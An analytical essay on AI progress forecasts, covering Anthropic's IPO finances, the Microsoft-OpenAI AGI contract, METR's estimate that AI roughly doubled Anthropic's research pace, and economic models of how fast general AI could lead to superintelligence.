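| Revenue, if it stays at the third-quarter level | 289 |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | −452 |
| Other costs, at the rate of early 2026 | −68 |
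| Left at the end of 2030 | 6 |

If its revenue didn't grow, Anthropic could just about meet its commitments until 2030, and would then have almost no money and about $449 billion still to pay. This calculation ignores tax, interest and any compute bought beyond those commitments. Revenue would also probably fall if Anthropic stopped buying more compute and its models fell behind. Even so, Anthropic could pay its bills for the next four years without AGI or even the growth rates of 2026, though it would need a much larger business to meet its commitments after 2030.

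The contracts also make it expensive to slow down. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risks. Zvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to slow down only if its competitors do too. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

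If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, it would still owe suppliers about $35 billion for compute over that time, and its lenders would still expect to be paid. It could use some of that computing capacity to serve customers. Ordinary shareholders couldn't force it to resume training, because Anthropic gave its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

### When the definition of AGI had a price

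For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI attached legal and financial consequences to building AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable technology by announcing that a vague condition had been met.

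A revised agreement in 2023 added a financial test. According to press reports, it defined "sufficient AGI" as a system capable of generating the maximum profits due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion, and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met this threshold. This was easier to measure but had little to do with intelligence. A popular product could pass even if it couldn't match people at most work, and a system that did research better than people might fail if OpenAI used it only internally.

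In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever was sooner. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

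Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $50 billion, a verdict that it had achieved AGI would have saved it $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense. Each company therefore had a strong reason to argue over the definition of AGI, whatever its engineers believed, and any panel would have had to choose among definitions whose forecast dates are decades apart.

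In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the definition of AGI in their contract with calendar dates. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology has advanced. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI had never declared that it had achieved AGI under any version of the contract, although it had a financial reason to do so.

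### The listing and the November market

Anthropic listed in a bad month for shares. Markets had already fallen sharply in October, when investors began to doubt that debt-funded data centres would earn enough soon enough, and rising interest rates added to their worries. According to Saini and Wang, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of receiving some of its financial results.

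Demand for the shares was nevertheless strong. Anthropic had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83 on 18 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the previous record of $75 billion, set by SpaceX in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97, on a day when the main American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

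Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, thinks the weakness of chip and infrastructure companies could mean that the market is starting to shift from buying "compute at any cost" to valuing what the compute produces. He expects Anthropic to do well, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his reading explains how Anthropic's shares could rise above their offer price in a falling market.

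Buying Anthropic's shares could make sense even for someone who doesn't expect it to build superintelligence. The technology writer John Gruber disagrees. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), he argues that buying them makes sense only for someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike AI. But suppose Anthropic eventually earns revenue equal to 1% of the $40 trillion market for knowledge work and keeps a quarter of it as profit. It would make $100 billion a year. At the first day's closing price, the whole company was worth about 17 times that, counting employees' options, and large, successful companies often trade at such multiples. Anthropic would need nearly six times its present revenue, which is ambitious but doesn't require AI that surpasses everyone at everything.

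The share price can't reveal when investors expect AGI, because it combines that belief with several others. Here are two invented investors:

| | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Anthropic's value with AGI | Value without AGI | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 10% | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Investor B | 50% | $2.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Investor B thinks AGI is five times as likely as Investor A does but expects competition and taxes to take most of the profit, so both would pay the same price. If the price rose, nobody could tell from that alone whether investors had become more confident about the technology or about Anthropic's ability to profit from it.

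The price of Anthropic's shares also does not reflect the risk of catastrophe. Zvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically. Every other investment would be worthless too, so an investor who fears that outcome has no financial reason to pay less for the shares than for anything else.

Short-term price movements are even less informative. Anthropic's value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars between the opening and the close on its first day of trading, although no news about AI emerged in those hours that could justify the change. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, counting employees' options, so a small group of traders could move the price a lot.

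For the same reasons, the November fall in share prices doesn't show that investors rejected METR's finding, from two weeks earlier, that Anthropic's progress had sped up. An investor could believe METR, expect a SAR in 2027, and still sell shares in companies that build data centres because she thought their customers would take until the 2030s to reorganise. The fall is better evidence that investors were worried about when AI spending would pay off than that they doubted what AI would be able to do.

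## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 depend on AI already making AI research much faster. Without that speed-up, the same trends point to 2028 or later. For most of 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond AI companies' own statements. METR's November assessment of Anthropic used internal data and is now the main evidence on the question.

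### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient training had become. In exchange for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

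Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of a doubled pace, though some disagreement remained. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline.

The main publishable evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. METR's figure of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is this ratio when the break between the two lines is in October 2025.

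That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Most of the alternatives came out near two, so the 1.1 is an outlier. More worrying, the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later change and make 1.9 too high. Or its rivals may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make the earlier frontier seem to rise faster than it did and make 1.4 too low.

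The slow baseline could make the speedup look much larger than it was. If Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was a fifth below normal, the ratio against its normal pace would be about 1.5, not 1.9. However, METR thinks the AECI has sometimes understated real-world gains, although it covers only tasks that are easy to grade. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't accelerated much, even though AI has started to solve famous open problems.

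### From a faster pace to AI's share of it

A pace 1.9 times the old one is a rise of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that rise, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the result is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Both round to the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7.

However, this calculation combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% is for October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the year was probably below 1.7. Its contribution by October 2026 could have been higher if the pace was still rising.

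Outsiders can examine only a little of the evidence for the 80%. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Researchers also described how they use it, and one told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", according to Rodriguez. METR considered other causes, such as hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

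Anthropic redacted most of the rest, which makes the estimate hard to check. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Besides the commercial reason for the redactions, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a reasonable safety argument, that helping competitors go faster would make the risks worse.

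McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

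### Why 1.7 times the pace takes more than 1.7 times the output

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive researchers must become for AI to speed up overall progress this much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Suppose growth in training compute and better software each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up.

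For the software part, Cotra uses a simple economic model (a Cobb-Douglas function) in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. The speed of software progress therefore rises with the square root of labour, and doubling or tripling it with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work.

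The same method gives the labour uplift that each of METR's ratios would require:

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, if it caused 80% of the rise | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | About 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 11 to 16 |

The ranges assume that software accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, and they leave out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. In the reverse calculation, making researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

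These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If labour accounted for a third of software progress instead of half, tripling that progress would take 27 times the labour rather than nine. AI could also help in ways the model leaves out, such as choosing better experiments or getting more work out of the same chips, which would reduce the required uplift.

Cotra points out that her rough figure of ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees report, which is double what they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the model is so flexible that the match is not strong evidence for either number.

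METR describes the staff reports as hard to interpret and gives them little weight. The twelvefold figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack and from interviews, according to The Indian Express. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, citing its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when their tasks had taken 19% longer.

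People can also overestimate the value of working faster, even when they are right about their speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only a factor of 1.4 to 2. Some of the extra work is presumably work nobody would have bothered to do before.

Output data doesn't rely on self-report but has other problems. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used the eightfold rise in Anthropic's daily code output to calculate that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, as long as each line was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Under Cotra's assumptions, a doubling of labour would raise the overall pace by about 20% to 30%. Kwa's lower bound therefore supports some speed-up from AI, but one well short of 1.7.

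### Other explanations for the break in the trend

The philosopher Toby Ord explains the AECI scores more simply. Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After accounting for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that these scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. He is right about what METR did, but his reply can only persuade people who already trust METR.

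*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted two days after METR's report, separates the jump in scores at Mythos from the trend after it. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores well, whereas METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no acceleration. If AI caused 80% of that increase in slope, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5. The later slope depends on a handful of models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October, so ratios of 1.4, 1.63 and 1.9 are all hard to rule out from the public chart.

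Anthropic said that AI didn't cause the jump. In a statement quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This is compatible with METR's view that AI's contribution grew over the year, but it means that a large part of the rise in the published scores is not evidence of AI speeding up AI research.

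*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread open since 2024, offers an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which practise working through problems before answering. Anthropic's rate showed no similar increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of the same training method a year later.

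Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. OpenAI's experience also weakens the argument that a one-off cause couldn't have sped up Anthropic's progress for a year. The best score on Epoch's public index has risen at roughly the same faster pace since 2024, so a change in training methods can speed up progress for a long time.

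Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company scaled up this kind of training later in the year. METR saw Anthropic's data on that training and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but no one else can repeat the comparison because of the redactions.

The claim that Anthropic was merely catching up is easier to check, because rivals' scores are public. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the claim expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result.

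According to Naam, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could also explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and companies also spend on experiments, staff and running AI agents. Spending on agents complicates the comparison, because a company that pays for thousands of them to do research is both spending more on inputs and getting more help from AI.

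### How the companies measure themselves

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development if AI progress speeds up enough. The threshold is met when overall progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section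 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and reported in a later filing that it had. The company based this partly on what it expected from its next models. The change is less dramatic than it sounds, because 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

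Anthropic's autumn system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, gave other estimates. According to Zvi, the card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at at least 1.5, and a card for one of its small Haiku models put it at about 1.7. Adding more internal models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. All three figures describe the change in overall pace, not how much of that change AI caused. Adding a few models can move the ratio by 0.2, which is another reason not to treat 1.9 as precise.

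Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's research that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so rating errors could affect the trend.

Even taken at face value, the index can't account for most of the speed-up. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' hours and now took none, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast. That is far below the four- to sixfold uplift that a pace of 1.7 seems to require. Most of the gain would have to come from help with the other 74% of the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that it does.

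OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents can do but no comparable estimate of pace. In September it reported how often its agents succeeded each month from January to July at real research tasks of different lengths, and it published a longer series in November. It also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of its agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to step in.

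### Agents that fail at most long tasks

Ramez Naam, the critic who has made the most use of OpenAI's data, estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Google's figures give about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from capabilities scores gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than a hundred times too high on this measure.

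Part of this gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, close to the two- or threefold shortfall that Redwood Research estimated for AI companies' internal tasks.

Naam's finding that the gap has been growing is harder to explain away, because a constant difference in timing wouldn't make it grow. Researchers may be handing over vaguer and more difficult work as models improve, so that a one-hour task in October is harder for an agent than a one-hour task in January. Or AI may be improving more slowly at messy work than at the clean tasks in an index, in which case METR's 1.9 would exaggerate the progress that matters most for reaching a SAR.

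In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, the original authors knew their problems well enough to see what was wrong with work that had run without trouble.

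METR could be right about Anthropic's pace even if agents usually fail at this kind of project. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each of which would take her eight hours to code and test. An agent succeeds at four of them, and she needs half an hour to check each of the ten attempts. She gets four working experiments for five hours of work instead of 32, so she is more than six times as productive, even though the agent is far below 80% reliability on tasks of that length. She still has to choose the ideas and interpret the results.

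This works only if bad results are quick to spot. If each attempt took her six hours to check, she would spend 60 hours on four experiments and would have done better to code them herself. So AI could be speeding up the well-specified parts of research a lot while helping little with the parts that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Anthropic could keep improving quickly this way for a while, but its researchers would still be doing the work that a SAR has to take over.

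The other possibility is that the companies differ. Naam's data comes from OpenAI and Google, while METR's comes from Anthropic, which had unreleased models that the others may not have matched. Naam wants Anthropic to publish success rates on its own research tasks, as OpenAI has done. If Anthropic's agents can also only handle tasks of about 15 minutes at 80% success, short horizons evidently don't stop AI from speeding up research. If they can handle tasks of several hours, OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to Anthropic. A METR-style study of OpenAI would also help, by showing whether the company has sped up even though its agents fail at most long tasks.

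## How long from general AI to superintelligence?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within months of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) think each improvement in AI will bring the next one sooner. A one-time doubling in the pace of AI research would only halve the time needed for each remaining step towards superintelligence.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

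Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Each machine might design a better successor but take longer to do it than the last one did, because the easy improvements get made first. Good also started from a machine that was already superintelligent, so his argument doesn't cover how long it takes to reach that point. Modern versions start with AI that only matches human researchers, and the question is whether AI would improve faster than the remaining problems get harder.

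### A race between better software and harder problems

Economists reduce this race to one number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

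With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. It therefore takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long, and progress accelerates. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so it takes 1.35 times as long and progress slows. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
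|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |

Even with an *r* above 1, superintelligence could take years. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes three years. If the first doubling took three weeks, the same gain would take under five months. The size of the initial jump, when AI takes over from people, therefore matters as much as *r*.

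That jump could be large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI agent uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

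The simple model leaves out most of what slows real research. Training a new model can take three months or more, however many researchers there are. AI also needs data, which it can produce itself in mathematics and coding by attempting problems and checking the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. The simple model also assumes that *r* stays the same. If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, software would become infinitely efficient after about four and a half years, so *r* must eventually fall below 1.

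It also treats more AI researchers and better AI researchers as the same thing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates them. Efficiency gains let a company run more AI on each chip, while capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. If people still had to do 5% of the work, research could go at most 20 times as fast, even with AI doing the rest instantly. Running more copies of the same AI wouldn't raise that limit, but a more capable AI could.

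### Estimates of r and of the speed

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, did much of the early work on these numbers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past progress in software that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated the speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their central value for *r* was 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

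A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence. That seems right to me as a criticism of the precision, though

 a range as wide as 0.4 to 3.6 hardly hides the uncertainty.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three fields of AI. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% interval was wholly above 1 in only one field. They measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The data also comes from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from added computing power, which would make the estimates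 too high. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed constant and nothing else slowed it. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

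The calculation oddly assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although large groups usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same *r* would give 23 months instead of 17. If it made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the tenfold speed-up would take well over three years. Even with the same *r*, estimates of how long the explosion takes can therefore range from one year to four.

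### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power

The main objection to a rapid intelligence explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had 20 million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones what others learn from big ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. Below 1, the shortage eventually stops extra researchers from helping. The table shows what a thousand times as many researchers would achieve with the same computing power, if the two inputs start out equally important:

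| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, and at that value limited computing power would be unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

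They then tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, since a test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times bigger. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more computing power.

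The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. If that ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second could be badly wrong because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

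In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an unlimited explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition they consider fairly implausible. But superintelligence doesn't require unlimited growth. At an elasticity of 0.9, with the same equal weights, extra researchers could still raise output about 500-fold before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. At 0.5, they could at most double it. So whether the elasticity is close to 1 or close to zero matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

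AI could also loosen the limit by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. It would have to keep getting better at this, though, because a single improvement only increases the number of useful experiments once.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, nine economists and researchers estimated how close AI development was to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, the point where it could keep accelerating without more people or chips (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is a stricter test than whether AI is currently speeding up research, since a company can also speed up research by buying more computing power.

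The paper models a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, more research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if an improvement in AI leads to a larger one after one full turn of the loop. With the paper's central numbers, this requires each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

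Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research depends on computing power as well as labour, so the true gain per point was probably below 9%. They concluded that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

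The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. Other estimates of efficiency growth in the same paper range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With everything else unchanged, a figure of 10 lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. A figure of 2.5, an estimate for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18%.

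The paper also came out before METR's November report on Anthropic, and a version was already circulating in July, when two of its authors described it in a note for METR (2026). The productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff has since doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the newest model is five points better on Epoch's index, or roughly four months of progress, the increase is 15% per point. If labour accounts for only half of research effort, the figure falls to 7%. These reports are therefore compatible both with a loop that has just reached the threshold and with one that is halfway there.

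METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled doesn't settle this either, because Anthropic was also adding computing power. Nobody has observed how its progress would change if it stopped adding more.

Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, but AI could reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If AI improved quickly only at work that is easy to check, a SAR might appear well before an AI that beats top experts at everything.

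Chan and colleagues published their paper in the same month. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They agreed that AI's contribution had not reached the threshold for an explosion, but thought that newer systems were probably approaching it. They found the evidence on computing power mixed and had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They concluded that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, a much weaker claim than that it will happen in 2027. They also wrote before METR's report.

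### From months to decades

The AI Futures Project expects a short gap. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 and consider it about as likely as not that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will follow before 2028. If both happen, the gap will be less than a year.

Forecasters who think computing power will be the bottleneck expect a longer gap. Researchers can use software improvements almost at once, but better chips require years of design, manufacturing and construction. AI research would still progress, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but its pace would depend on how fast companies could build and power data centres. A SAR might then need several years to produce superintelligence, and longer if power runs short or local opposition blocks construction. Such opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to fall through in the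 first three months of 2026.

The gap is even longer if superintelligence has to master fields where progress depends on physical experiments. A SAR could design a better robot hand in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build and test it.

AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have mostly expected a long gap. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2022, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI.

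The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is larger than it appears from these figures. HLMI includes physical work, so if AI research accelerates first, superintelligence at desk work could exist before robots can do jobs like plumbing cheaply. Someone who shared the AI Futures Project's view would therefore give a probability far above 10%.

Yet in the 2023 survey, a little over half of respondents gave at least roughly even odds to a version of Good's argument. It held that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The low estimates may be partly because many researchers hadn't thought of this feedback loop until the question described it, but we can't tell from the survey whether considering it would change their minds.

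People often call this gap the "takeoff" and argue over whether it will be fast or slow. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed measuring it by economic growth instead of AI's abilities. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI could therefore improve gradually and still transform the economy faster than anyone has experienced. A software explosion lasting only months would probably count as fast, because earlier systems would have had little time to raise output.

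### What a short gap would mean for deployment

Suppose a company builds general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence the following June. A bank that takes eighteen months to test a new system, get regulatory approval and retrain its staff would finish in March 2029, when its system would have been obsolete for nine months. Many firms would never adopt that generation of AI, either because they went straight from the tools of 2026 to something much more capable or because they were waiting for a better system they expected soon.

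The AI company might not want to sell its general AI widely either. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers is based on all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the chips that serve its customers. A company that expected a few months of research to produce superintelligence would have a strong reason to move those chips to research, though it would still need revenue to pay its suppliers. General AI could then be scarce and expensive during the period when some forecasters expect rapid adoption.

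A ten-year gap would give firms time to reorganise around general AI, courts and regulators time to learn from its mistakes, and safeguards time to catch up. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time, so faster design helps the virus more.

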